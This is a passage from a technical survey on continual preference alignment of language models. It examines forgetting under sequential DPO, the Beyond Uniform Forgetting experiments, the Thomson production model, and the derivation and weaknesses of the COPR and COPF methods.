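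Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this loss covers only prompts from the current stage. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives a general objective for continual alignment with three parts: a loss on current preferences, a term that keeps the policy close to earlier ones, and an optional term for a memory of old preferences. Plain sequential DPO has the loss on current preferences but no memory, and only the reference policy keeps it close to earlier policies. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also points out that when two criteria apply to the same responses, second-stage DPO weights each pair only by how well the policy orders it on the new criterion, even if the old criterion favors the other response.

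*φ-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that handle both images and text, takes a more optimistic view and treats the previous model as a safeguard against forgetting. But its preference pairs contrast an output that retains old knowledge with one that has lost it. The model is therefore trained to remember by the data themselves, unlike with ordinary preference data for a new task.

The reference does carry earlier preferences in one sense. If both stages reached their ideal policies, the formula for the ideal policy would apply twice:

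$$\pi_2^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1^*(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In theory, the two rewards add up, so the result would be a compromise between them and the order of training would not matter. If the second stage had kept the original model $\pi_0$ as its reference, $r_1$ would drop out of the formula. In practice, the second dataset only fixes the difference between the two responses in each of its pairs, so the trained policy may end up far from that compromise.

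### Eight training runs

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model forgets under plain sequential DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about 8 billion parameters, on four pairs of objectives, taking each pair in both orders and testing both objectives after every stage.

To save memory they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

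$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $s$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. This experiment used a rank of 32, so $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, and the correction contains about 262,000 numbers. Across the model, the corrections, known as adapters, had 84 million parameters, or about 1% of the total. The second stage continued training the adapter from the first.

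The four datasets differ in how their objectives relate:

- HH-RLHF contains the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The two objectives have almost entirely different prompts.
- HelpSteer2 has ratings of several qualities of a response. The researchers used those for verbosity (how much detail it gives) and coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer, so the preference is much easier to learn.
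- UltraFeedback has scores for following instructions and for honesty, which tend to reward the same responses.

The researchers always compared the trained policy with the original model, even though the reference model used in training had changed. Their margin is the average difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses. Their relative accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the policy favors the preferred response more strongly than the original model did. A relative accuracy of 50% means no net change from the original model. It does not measure how often the policy ranks pairs correctly.

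| Dataset | Objective | Accuracy after stage 1, if trained first | Accuracy after stage 2, if trained first | Accuracy after stage 2, if trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
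| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

The largest loss was in helpfulness on HH-RLHF. After the model had trained on harmlessness, its helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, losing two thirds of its gain over the neutral 50%. The margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228. With the $\beta$ of 0.3 used here, the first stage had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a typical factor of about 11, which fell to about 2 after the second stage. When the order was reversed, harmlessness lost about a third of its gain.

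On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96% after helpfulness training, and its average margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9. Helpfulness, the weaker preference in this dataset, lost more than half its accuracy gain when harmlessness training followed. This loss doesn't show in the average margin, which nearly doubled from 0.622 to 1.230 because large increases on some pairs outweighed decreases on many others.

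On HelpSteer2, the easily learned preference for verbosity lost a sixth of its gain, while coherence lost more than half. On UltraFeedback, training on honesty after instruction following improved instruction following. The two objectives overlap so much that training on instruction following alone had already brought honesty to 84.3%.

### Forgetting or compromise?

The last two columns of the table suggest that forgetting may not be the main cause of these losses, although most of them look like it. If later training were mainly erasing earlier preferences, the objective trained last should have a clear advantage. Across all eight objectives, accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points higher on average when the objective was trained last. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, finished at 57.4% when trained first and 58.7% when trained second, while harmlessness did slightly better in both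 datasets when trained first. A 1.3-point gap is within the sampling error of a single accuracy near 60%, which is about 1.5 points for the larger test sets (1,000 pairs) and 2.4 for the smallest (422 pairs).

This roughly matches the formula for two ideal stages, in which the rewards add up and, where they conflict, each objective ends up below the level it reached alone. The margins mostly show the same pattern. Verbosity, for example, finished at nearly the same margin whether it was trained first (3.776) or second (3.780), but coherence did better when trained second (1.023) than first (0.720).

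The results on HH-RLHF after a single stage also point to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on harmlessness alone reduced helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, well below neutral, and training on helpfulness alone reduced harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. The model had not yet trained on the second objective, so forgetting does not explain these drops. The second stage then had to make up the deficit as well as teach the new objective.

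Bhandari and colleagues did not train a model on both objectives at once, so it is unclear how much of the loss is avoidable. If such a model also reached only about 58% on each objective, then almost none of the loss would be due to sequential training. Joint training beat sequential training in the COPR experiments described earlier, but those models were trained to imitate the best responses, not with DPO.

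### Which preferences change

Averages can also hide opposite changes in individual pairs. For each test pair, the researchers measured how the second stage changed the difference between the policy's average log-probability per token on the preferred response and on the rejected one. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the difference grew in 39% of helpfulness pairs and shrank in most of the others. In the opposite order, it grew in 47.5% of harmlessness pairs and shrank in about as many. On UltraFeedback, it grew in about 80% of pairs in either order.

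They then sorted the pairs into quarters by how strongly the policy had favored the preferred response after the first stage. On HH-RLHF, the quarter with the strongest helpfulness preferences lost the most, an average of 0.093 per token, while the weakest quarter barely changed. This pattern alone proves little, because some pairs score high partly by chance and tend to score lower when measured again. But on UltraFeedback the strongest quarter gained by far the most, between 0.8 and 1.0 per token, which this effect cannot explain. Later training can evidently reinforce strong preferences as well as weaken them.

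The two measures do not always agree. On HelpSteer2, the per-token preference for more verbose responses grew in 61% of pairs, even though relative accuracy for verbosity fell by six points. Relative accuracy sums log-probabilities over the whole response and compares them with the original model's, while the per-token measure does neither. The summing may explain part of the disagreement, because responses in pairs chosen for their difference in verbosity presumably differ a good deal in length.

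### Do the objectives pull against each other?

If two objectives conflict directly, each step of training on the second should undo some of the first. Bhandari and colleagues looked for this in the gradients. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the current loss, $g_2$. If $g_1$ is the gradient of the old objective's loss and the step size is $\eta$, a plain gradient step changes the old loss by approximately

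$$-\eta\; g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

The old loss rises if the gradients point in opposite directions (cosine −1) and stays the same, to a first approximation, if they are at right angles (cosine 0).

The average cosine between the gradients, measured a few times per run, was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, so the gradients were almost exactly at right angles. This is evidence against direct opposition as the main cause of the losses. The researchers describe the evidence as suggestive and consider other explanations more likely, such as gradual drift in the parameters, a stronger training signal for one objective than the other, or the lack of old data in the second stage.

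It may be weaker than that, because the cosine was also near zero on UltraFeedback (+0.004 and −0.001), where training on one objective clearly helped the other and the gradients should have been aligned. A measure that misses such strong agreement could also miss opposition, and the HH-RLHF results after a single stage look like opposition. The cause may be noise, since the gradient from a small batch differs from the gradient over the full dataset. With 84 million parameters, even two batches for the same objective might give nearly perpendicular gradients. Comparing two such batches would show what cosine to expect when objectives fully agree.

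The second diagnostic compared the adapter after the first stage, treated as one long list of numbers, with the change made to it in the second. The two were also nearly perpendicular, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that later training moves the adapter sideways and does not reverse it. However, LoRA normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. With the usual default settings, the random values alone would give an adapter of this size a length of about 48.9. After the first stage, the measured lengths were between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run. The researchers were therefore probably comparing the second-stage change mostly with the random starting point, not with anything the model had learned, and almost any update would be nearly perpendicular to those random values.

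The distance the adapter moved is more informative, though it does not by itself determine how much the model forgets. The second stage changed the adapter by about 5% of its length on HelpSteer2, 9% on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 16% on UltraFeedback. This ranking follows the number of training steps per stage, which was under 70 for HelpSteer2, about 280 for HH-RLHF and 875 for UltraFeedback. But the adapter moved furthest on UltraFeedback, where nothing was forgotten, and the equal movements on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had different effects on harmlessness.

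### How far the results reach

The experiment covers one model and two stages, with a single random seed. Losses might accumulate over five or ten stages, or level off. The researchers used no replay, unlike the DPO baseline in the COPR comparisons. They also scored only existing responses, without generating new ones. DPO's loss function depends only on the gap between two responses, so both can become less likely while the gap widens. A policy may therefore still rank an old pair correctly but write something quite different from the preferred response.

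Training only adapters may also have limited the damage. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found in *CapTrack* that models with higher-rank adapters learned more about a legal domain but lost more of their general ability. The researchers trained the adapters to imitate example answers instead of using preference pairs, but training all of a model's weights with DPO could well show the same trade-off.

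Thede and colleagues mainly compare DPO with imitation. They fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tracked general abilities with 28 benchmarks. A single stage of DPO reduced scores by 2.4% on average. In a control experiment with matched training conditions, DPO reduced scores by 2.7% and imitation by 12.7%. But in the legal experiments, DPO lowered some models' scores on multilingual tasks by about 9% and made Llama models refuse unsafe requests 7% less often. These figures measure how one stage of DPO affects abilities a model already had, so they do not show whether a second stage preserves the preferences taught in the first.

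### Two DPO stages in a production model

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) rely on this comparison in *Thomson*. They built a model for legal, tax and news work at the information company Thomson Reuters from an open model with 397 billion parameters, and a smaller version from another open model. They first changed the model's values, partly with a round of DPO, and trained it on 200 billion tokens of curated text. They then ran two DPO stages in a row, followed by reinforcement learning. They left out a separate imitation stage because it tends to cause rapid forgetting.

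The first of the two stages taught the model broad preferences, and the second taught it to carry out long research tasks, which included searching for sources before answering instead of inventing citations. Chen and colleagues trained all the weights. Unlike plain DPO, their loss averages the implicit reward over the tokens of a response, so that length has less influence, and adds an imitation term that raises the probability of the preferred response. This term prevents the problem described above, in which both responses become less likely.

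They also took precautions against forgetting. The first stage included "rehearsal" pairs on mathematics, safety, science and other languages, meant to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened. The second stage used a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model, a lower learning rate and a single pass through the data.

Chen and colleagues used an automated search to choose the proportions of the first-stage data. The resulting mixture reached 0.70 on their combined score for the evaluation tasks, compared with 0.20 for the best mixture they had found by hand. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large model than the hand-made one, so others may not be able to reuse such proportions.

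| Ability | Relative change after the first stage |
|---|---|
| Multilingual tasks | +9.1% |
| Legal summarization | +5.6% |
| General reasoning | +5.1% |
| Legal reasoning | +4.7% |
| Safety and values | +4.5% |
| Coding | −2.9% |
| Writing | −3.3% |

The rehearsal data directly covered languages and safety, so part of those gains may be recovery from earlier damage. Chen and colleagues don't list coding and writing, which got worse, among the rehearsal subjects. Their results after the first stage are direct evidence that one carefully prepared round of DPO can leave most abilities intact, but they don't isolate DPO's contribution, since the imitation term and the rehearsal data may have prevented much of the damage.

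Chen and colleagues say that DPO forgets less than imitation in their experience, but the measurements they cite are from *CapTrack*, which shares some of their researchers. They did test whether DPO made the model's responses too uniform for reinforcement learning to improve on. For each prompt, they sampled several responses and recorded the expected best reward among $k$ of them. On prompts that neither stage had used, this reward was higher after both stages than before, for every $k$ they tried. The model had become more reliable on a single attempt and could still find better responses with more attempts.

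That test compares the model before the first stage with the model after the second. Chen and colleagues do not separately report how the second stage affected the gains from the first, which would show whether the model forgot between DPO stages. The finished large model scored 39.9 on coding, compared with 43.9 for the open model it started from. The score had already fallen to 40.9 after the change of values, so the two later DPO stages are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

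## How can a model fit a new ranking and hold the old ones without a reward model?

Sequential DPO carries earlier preferences forward only through the model each stage starts from. COPR also keeps a small record of them. For each ranked set of responses, it computes in advance how the policy should divide its probability among the responses, then trains the policy to match. It stores some of these targets as the record, so that later training can check the policy against them. The targets come from the formula for the ideal policy in RLHF, with a fixed rule based on rank replacing the learned reward. Zhang and colleagues published the method in 2025 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), after two earlier versions that differ from it in important details.

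### Removing the normalizing sum

The formula for the ideal policy on task $t$ includes $Z_t(x)$, the sum over every response the model could write. DPO removes this sum by subtracting one response's implicit reward from another's. COPR removes it by division. Let $Y_x$ be the set of $J$ responses that people ranked for prompt $x$. Rescaling the ideal policy's probabilities for these responses so that they add up to one gives

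$$P_t^*(y \mid Y_x) = \frac{\pi_t^*(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in Y_x} \pi_t^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y' \in Y_x} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Each probability in the middle expression contains the same factor $1/Z_t(x)$, so this factor cancels. The remaining sum has only $J$ terms, often just two. Zhang and colleagues call $P_t^*$ the sampling distribution. It gives each response's share of the total probability that the policy assigns to the ranked set.

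The average reward for a prompt is a second unknown that cancels in the same way. We can write the reward as $r_t(x,y) = A(x,y) + \delta(x)$, where $\delta(x)$ is that average and $A(x,y)$, the advantage, is how far a response's reward is above or below it. The factor $e^{\delta(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out. To compute the targets, a developer needs the previous policy's probabilities, a value for $\beta$ and an advantage for each response.

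### A reward computed from rank

In RLHF, the advantages would come from a reward model. Zhang and colleagues instead work out what a reward model's scores would look like if its training had only just begun. When people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the reward model's loss raises the score of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ by

$$\eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big).$$

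If all scores start near zero, $\sigma$ is about one half, so every comparison moves both scores by about $\eta/2$. The response in place $j$, counting from the worst, beats $j-1$ others and loses to $J-j$. Its score after the first step is therefore

$$r_j \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\big[(j-1) - (J-j)\big] = \eta\Big(j - \frac{J+1}{2}\Big).$$

The early-training assumption is that the reward rises linearly with rank, so four responses get evenly spaced scores of $-1.5\eta$, $-0.5\eta$, $0.5\eta$ and $1.5\eta$.

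Zhang and colleagues justify stopping so early by citing Azar and colleagues (2023), who argue that RLHF stays close to its reference policy partly because reward models underfit their data. But even one pass through a dataset takes hundreds of steps, and the scores do not stay linear in rank. *COPF* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first version of the method, simulated reward-model training and found that the scores were roughly linear at first, then spread out and became nonlinear as $\sigma$ flattened.

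The calculation also assumes that training can change each score independently. A real reward model computes its scores from the text. If accurate answers win for many prompts, it can learn to score an accurate answer far above its rivals for a new prompt, which a rule based only on rank cannot do.

For the size of the scores, Zhang and colleagues use a different argument. They assume that the rewards of the $J$ responses are independent and uniformly distributed, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The distance $R$ between the highest and lowest reward then satisfies

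$$P(R \le a) = J(1-a)\,a^{J-1} + a^J.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters $J-1$ and 2, whose mean is $(J-1)/(J+1)$. The mean distance is 1/3 for two responses and 0.6 for four. Zhang and colleagues draw a number $r_x$ from this distribution for each prompt and set

$$A(x, y_j) = r_x \cdot \frac{2j - J - 1}{J - 1}, \qquad r_x \sim \mathrm{Beta}(J-1,\, 2).$$

The worst response gets $-r_x$, the best gets $+r_x$, and the others are evenly spaced between them. They call this the moderate reward function.

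The derivation and the formula use the random draw differently. In the derivation, it is the whole distance from the worst reward to the best, but in the formula it is the distance from the middle to either end, so the formula spreads the rewards twice as far. Because the targets depend only on the advantage divided by $\beta$, this has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The uniform-reward assumption also has little evidence behind it. *COPF* had offered a normal distribution as one option, because other researchers had found that advantages roughly follow a bell curve. Uniform rewards are practical because they give a simple formula and a limit that no draw can exceed. The uniform-reward and early-training assumptions also give different results for longer rankings. Going from two responses to four triples the distance from worst to best under the early-training assumption, but multiplies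 the average distance by only 1.8 if rewards are uniform.

For preference pairs, the straight line makes no difference, because any two points lie on one. Only the size of the reward matters, and it is drawn at random, regardless of the responses. Suppose one pair contrasts a good answer with a slightly clumsier one, and another contrasts a good answer with dangerous advice. Because $r_x$ comes from the same distribution for both pairs, the trivial difference has an even chance of getting the larger reward. The rule records the order of the responses but not how strongly people preferred one to another. Some information about strength may still get through when people disagree, because similar pairs then have opposite labels and their effects partly cancel.

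### How moderate are the targets?

Take a pair for which the previous policy favors the wrong response, with a share of 0.4 for the preferred one and 0.6 for the other. Let $r_x$ be 1/3, its average for a pair, so that the advantages are +1/3 and −1/3. With two responses, the formula for the target becomes a rule about odds:

$$\frac{P_t^*(y_w)}{P_t^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{2r_x/\beta}.$$

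The odds start at 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67, and the second factor depends heavily on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds grow | Target share of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 786 | 0.998 |

Zhang and colleagues designed the fixed reward to keep the policy's preferences within a reasonable range and to preserve some variety in its responses. In this example, it does so at $\beta = 0.5$, where the rejected response keeps a share of 0.28, but not at $\beta = 0.1$, where the share is 0.002. The limit on the reward therefore usefully limits the target only when $\beta$ is large enough.

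The ACL paper does not give the value of $\beta$. In the February 2024 preprint of *COPR*, Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 and suggested a range from 0.1 to 1.0. That version had no random draw and assigned advantages of +1/2 and −1/2 to the two responses in a pair. With these advantages, the target in the example is 0.83 at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 0.9999 at $\beta = 0.1$.

In the ACL version, the target also depends on $r_x$, which is drawn at random. At $\beta = 0.5$, $r_x$ is below 0.1 for about 19% of pairs, which in the example would leave the preferred response with a share below 0.50. For another 16%, $r_x$ is above 0.6, which would raise that share above 0.88. The two groups could contain the same kinds of responses with equally clear preferences.

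Longer rankings follow the same pattern. If the previous policy gives four responses equal shares and $r_x$ is 0.6, the target shares at $\beta = 0.5$ are about 0.05, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.57 from worst to best. Each step up the ranking multiplies the share by 2.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 55 and the best response gets a 98% share, so the order of the other three hardly matters.

The target does not always rank the responses in the order that people chose. If the previous policy split its probability between two responses, with 0.2 on the preferred one and 0.8 on the other, the target at $\beta = 0.5$ would put 0.49 on the preferred one, so the policy should still slightly favor the other. The same is true of RLHF's ideal policy, because it also adjusts an existing policy instead of replacing it.

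With real text, the initial split can be far more extreme. The formulas use the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If the tokens have an average probability of one half, and the preferred response is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the odds of the preferred response are about one in a million before training. Multiplying those odds by 3.79 raises them to about four in a million. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would make the shares more even, but the formulas don't do this.

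### Fitting the targets

The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, has a sampling distribution of its own, $P_\theta(y \mid Y_x)$, which comes from rescaling its probabilities for the ranked responses in the same way. The ACL version minimizes the average squared difference between the logarithms of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{y \in Y_x}\Big(\log P_\theta(y \mid Y_x) - \log P_t^*(y \mid Y_x)\Big)^2\right].$$

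In the example with targets of 0.72 and 0.28, the policy starts at 0.4 and 0.6, with a loss of 0.45. The loss falls to zero when the policy reaches the targets. If training overshoots and the preferred response's share reaches 0.90, the loss rises to 0.57, and the next steps bring the share back down.

On a single pair, DPO's loss never stops rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This is a particular concern with experience replay, because the policy sees the same few old pairs repeatedly and can widen the gap each time. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap widened on the stored samples when they trained DPO with replay. In COPR, a stored pair that already matches its target has no further effect on the policy.

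The February 2024 preprint used the KL divergence between the two sampling distributions instead of the squared loss. The KL divergence weights each response's error by the share that the current policy gives that response. If people liked a response that the policy almost never generates, with a share of 1%, its error gets a weight of only 1%. The ACL paper gives this as the reason for switching to equal weights.

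The PyTorch snippet in the preprint, however, computes the divergence in the opposite direction. PyTorch's function weights each error by the target share, which is large for a response that people liked, even if the policy gives it a small share. If the experiments used this snippet, the problem that the ACL paper describes would have affected the formula but not the training.

Equal weights also have a drawback when $\beta$ is small, because logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. Suppose the targets are 0.998 and 0.002, and the policy has reached 0.98 and 0.02. People would probably notice little difference between this policy and the target. But the squared error in log probability is 5.3 for the rejected response and 0.0003 for the preferred one, so nearly all the training effort goes into lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely.

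### What a few responses leave open

Matching shares within a ranked set is a weaker requirement than matching the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues connect the two in their Proposition 1, which states that a policy equals the ideal policy for a prompt if and only if the two policies' sampling distributions agree on every subset of the possible responses that contains at least two responses but not all of them.

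Identical policies have identical shares, which proves one direction. For the other direction, if $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$ have the same shares within a subset, then $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \gamma\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$ for every response $y$ in it, with the same constant $\gamma$ throughout. Two subsets that share a response must have the same $\gamma$, because that response has only one probability under each policy. Overlapping subsets therefore give all possible responses the same $\gamma$. Both policies' probabilities add up to one over all responses, so $\gamma$ must be 1 and the policies are identical.

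Suppose a model could write only three responses, A, B and C. If A must be twice as likely as B, and B three times as likely as C, the probabilities must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so two comparisons are enough to determine the whole policy. This works only because no other response can have any probability.

If people ranked only two of the vast number of responses a language model could give, training fixes the ratio between their probabilities but not the total. The constant $\gamma$ is then free. A policy could match the targets perfectly with a $\gamma$ of 0.001, which would make both responses a thousand times less likely than under the ideal policy and move the missing probability to responses that nobody ranked.

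Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum for how far such a policy is from the ideal one. If $p$ is the total probability of the ranked responses under the ideal policy, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) \;\ge\; \gamma p \log \gamma + (1 - \gamma p)\log\frac{1 - \gamma p}{1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the minimum is about 2.4, a large departure. They use $p = 0.95$ as their illustration, but $p$ is tiny for ordinary text. A 50-token summary whose tokens have an average probability of one half has a total probability of about $10^{-15}$. When $p$ is this small, the minimum is almost zero even if $\gamma$ falls to nothing, so the bound does not show that losing this probability does any harm. Their training curves are better evidence of harm, because a run in which the ranked responses lost much of their probability also learned the preferences less well, as measured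 by the preference metric.

The targets themselves provide no direct control over $\gamma$, so Zhang and colleagues add an ordinary imitation term for the response that people ranked highest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_J \mid x)\big].$$

The ranked responses together must have at least as much probability as the best one, so raising the best response's probability also raises their minimum total. As a side effect, if the imitation term doubles the probability of the preferred response and the policy keeps to its targets, the probability of the rejected response must double too. The imitation term mainly prevents the policy from drifting towards text that nobody ranked.

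Neither the proposition nor the imitation term tests whether the targets are right. The policy in the proof is ideal for the reward used to derive it. If the fixed reward poorly describes what people want, a model that fits it perfectly reproduces its errors.

### How stored targets hold the old preferences

After each task, COPR stores a random sample of the task's prompts and ranked responses with their target shares, which add just two numbers per preference pair. The targets depend on the policy at the start of the task, so without them the developer would have to keep every earlier model and run it again. DPO with replay could store its reference probabilities similarly, but its loss would still have no stopping point.

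When a new task arrives, training proceeds in these steps:

1. Use the previous policy and the fixed reward to compute the targets for the new rankings.
2. Measure how far this policy already is from the stored targets of each old task $i$. The average squared log error becomes that task's threshold, $d_i$.
3. Train on the new rankings, while a penalty for each old task pulls the policy towards its stored targets.
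4. Adjust the strength of each penalty after every step, depending on whether the policy has moved beyond that task's threshold.
5. Add a sample of the new task to the store.

The thresholds turn retention into a set of constraints, one for each old task:

$$C_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R_i}\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{y \in Y_x}\Big(\log P_\theta(y \mid Y_x) - \log P_i^*(y \mid Y_x)\Big)^2\right] - d_i \;\le\; 0,$$

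where $R_i$ is the stored sample from task $i$. In words, the policy may learn the new task as long as it gets no further from the old targets than it was at the start.

Gradient descent cannot enforce such a limit directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that gives each constraint an adjustable weight $\lambda_i$, and train the policy on

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_{i<t} \lambda_i\, C_i(\theta)\Big].$$

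After each step, they update the multipliers by

$$\ln \lambda_i \;\leftarrow\; \ln \lambda_i + \alpha\,\lambda_i\, C_i(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If the policy has broken the constraint for film reviews, $C_i$ is positive and the weight on film reviews rises. It falls again once the policy is back within the limit. Working with the logarithm keeps every multiplier positive. The factor $\lambda_i$ on the right means that a large multiplier changes quickly, whereas one that has fallen close to zero takes a long time to recover.

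The threshold affects the policy only by determining whether the multipliers on the old targets' loss rise or fall. It is a constant, so it drops out of the policy's gradient, and the old targets influence the policy whether or not the policy violates the constraint. If the multipliers stayed fixed, COPR would amount to replaying old samples with its own loss.

The multipliers may have moved very little in the experiments. The February 2024 preprint used $\alpha = 0.001$, batches of 64 and a single pass through the data, so the second task's roughly 15,000 examples took about 230 steps. If the policy forgot everything it had learned about the earlier example pair and went from its target of 0.83 back to 0.4, the KL divergence used in that version would be about 0.47. If every old pair were that far over its threshold throughout the second task, a multiplier starting at 1 would end at only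 about 1.12.

In the preprint's sensitivity tests, Zhang and colleagues report that average accuracy barely changed when they made $\alpha$ ten times smaller (0.772, against 0.774 before) but fell to 0.761 when they fixed every multiplier at 1. This is puzzling because the smaller $\alpha$ should have kept the multipliers almost constant. If they also started at 1, training should have gone almost the same way as with fixed multipliers. The difference in accuracy may come from another starting value, from much larger violations than in the example, or from chance.

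The constraints cover only the shares within each ranked set, and the imitation term applies only to the current task, so nothing directly prevents the total probability of the old responses from falling. While learning to summarize, the policy could satisfy the constraint exactly by keeping the correct ratio between a good and a bad answer to an old question, yet become much less likely to write either.

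### Can small losses add up?

COPR remeasures the thresholds at the start of each task, using the current policy. This would be harmless if the policy met every constraint exactly, because its error on old targets could never rise and any improvement would lower the threshold for the next task.

But the penalties don't guarantee that the policy ends a task within its limits, especially if the multipliers respond slowly. Suppose the error on the first task is 0.10 when the second task begins and 0.13 when it ends. The third task then starts with a threshold of 0.13 instead of 0.10. If the error rose by the same amount in ten successive tasks, it would reach 0.40, although the policy had never exceeded its current threshold by more than 0.03. The stored targets would still pull the policy back towards the original preferences, but the multipliers would enforce only the latest threshold.

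One remedy would be to measure the threshold once, just after the policy has learned the task, and keep it fixed. This would be stricter, and with many tasks it could make new preferences harder to learn. The main benchmark has only three tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether losses accumulate over a long sequence.

Measuring error on a small sample is also risky because the policy trains on that same sample. With 5% replay, the store holds about 1,760 of the 35,200 training examples from the first task. The policy could fit these closely enough to satisfy the constraint while its preferences on the other 95% drift. A separate stored sample that the policy never trains on would give a more reliable threshold, but it would require storing more old data.

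### Three versions and a scoring module

Between versions, Zhang and colleagues changed the reward, the loss and the way they protect old tasks, so results for one version may not apply to another.

| Version | Reward | Fitting loss | Imitation term | Protection of old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPF, October 2023 | Linear in rank, or sorted draws from a bell curve | KL divergence | No | Stored targets for 1% of old data, with fixed weights |
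| COPR preprint, February 2024 | Linear in rank, fixed size | KL divergence | Yes | Stored targets for 5% of old data, with thresholds and multipliers |
| COPR, ACL 2025 | Linear in rank, random size | Squared log difference | Yes | Stored targets for 5% of old data, with thresholds and multipliers |

The bell-curve option in *COPF* draws one value for each response from a normal distribution, sorts the values and assigns the highest to the best response. The gaps between the values of neighboring responses are uneven, but they are still unrelated to how strongly people preferred one response to the next.

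*COPF* also has an optional scoring module that lets the policy learn from responses nobody has ranked. RLHF can do this because its reward model scores any text. The module is a value head, a small extra layer on the policy that outputs a number for each response. It trains at the same time as the policy, using the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model. Once it has learned from labeled rankings, it ranks unlabeled responses by score. COPF then applies its fixed reward to that ranking, so the scores affect only the order of the responses.

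This effectively brings back a reward model, though one that adds few parameters because it shares the rest with the policy. It is also subject to forgetting, like the single reward model that CPPO carries forward. Because it is trained only on labeled data, it can apply old preferences to a new subject but can't detect that people want something different there.

In a later revision of that paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the module on the benchmark of 18 Reddit forums. They trained it on the first six forums, then used its rankings in place of the human ones for the other twelve. Average accuracy was 0.887, compared with 0.897 when they used human rankings for all 18. Helpful answers rank higher in all the forums, so the test is relatively easy for a module that transfers old preferences.

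The ACL paper does not include the module, but the February 2024 preprint contains traces of it. The preprint's text defines the reward by a fixed formula and lists COPR as needing no reward model, but its code computes the targets from an undefined variable called `rm_score`. *COPF* uses the phrase "RM score" for the output of the value head. The code also detaches the variable, which stops gradients from flowing back through it. That step would be needed if the score came from a network in training, but would do nothing if it were computed from rank.

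None of this proves that the experiments used a learned score. Programmers often detach values as a precaution, and the same lines would work if `rm_score` held the fixed advantages. A table caption in the preprint mentions a "model-based reward version" whose reward model shares the policy's network, so the code may have served both versions. But the preprint does not specify which version produced its main results. If they came from the version with learned scores, they would not show how well the fixed reward works.

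## What other ways of protecting earlier preferences have been built on DPO?

COPR replaces DPO's loss with a fixed target for each ranking, but other methods keep the loss and add safeguards for earlier preferences. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to pairs that the policy has already learned, mixes old pairs into the training data, and edits the change in the model's weights after each task before making it permanent.

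### A loss that fades on learned pairs

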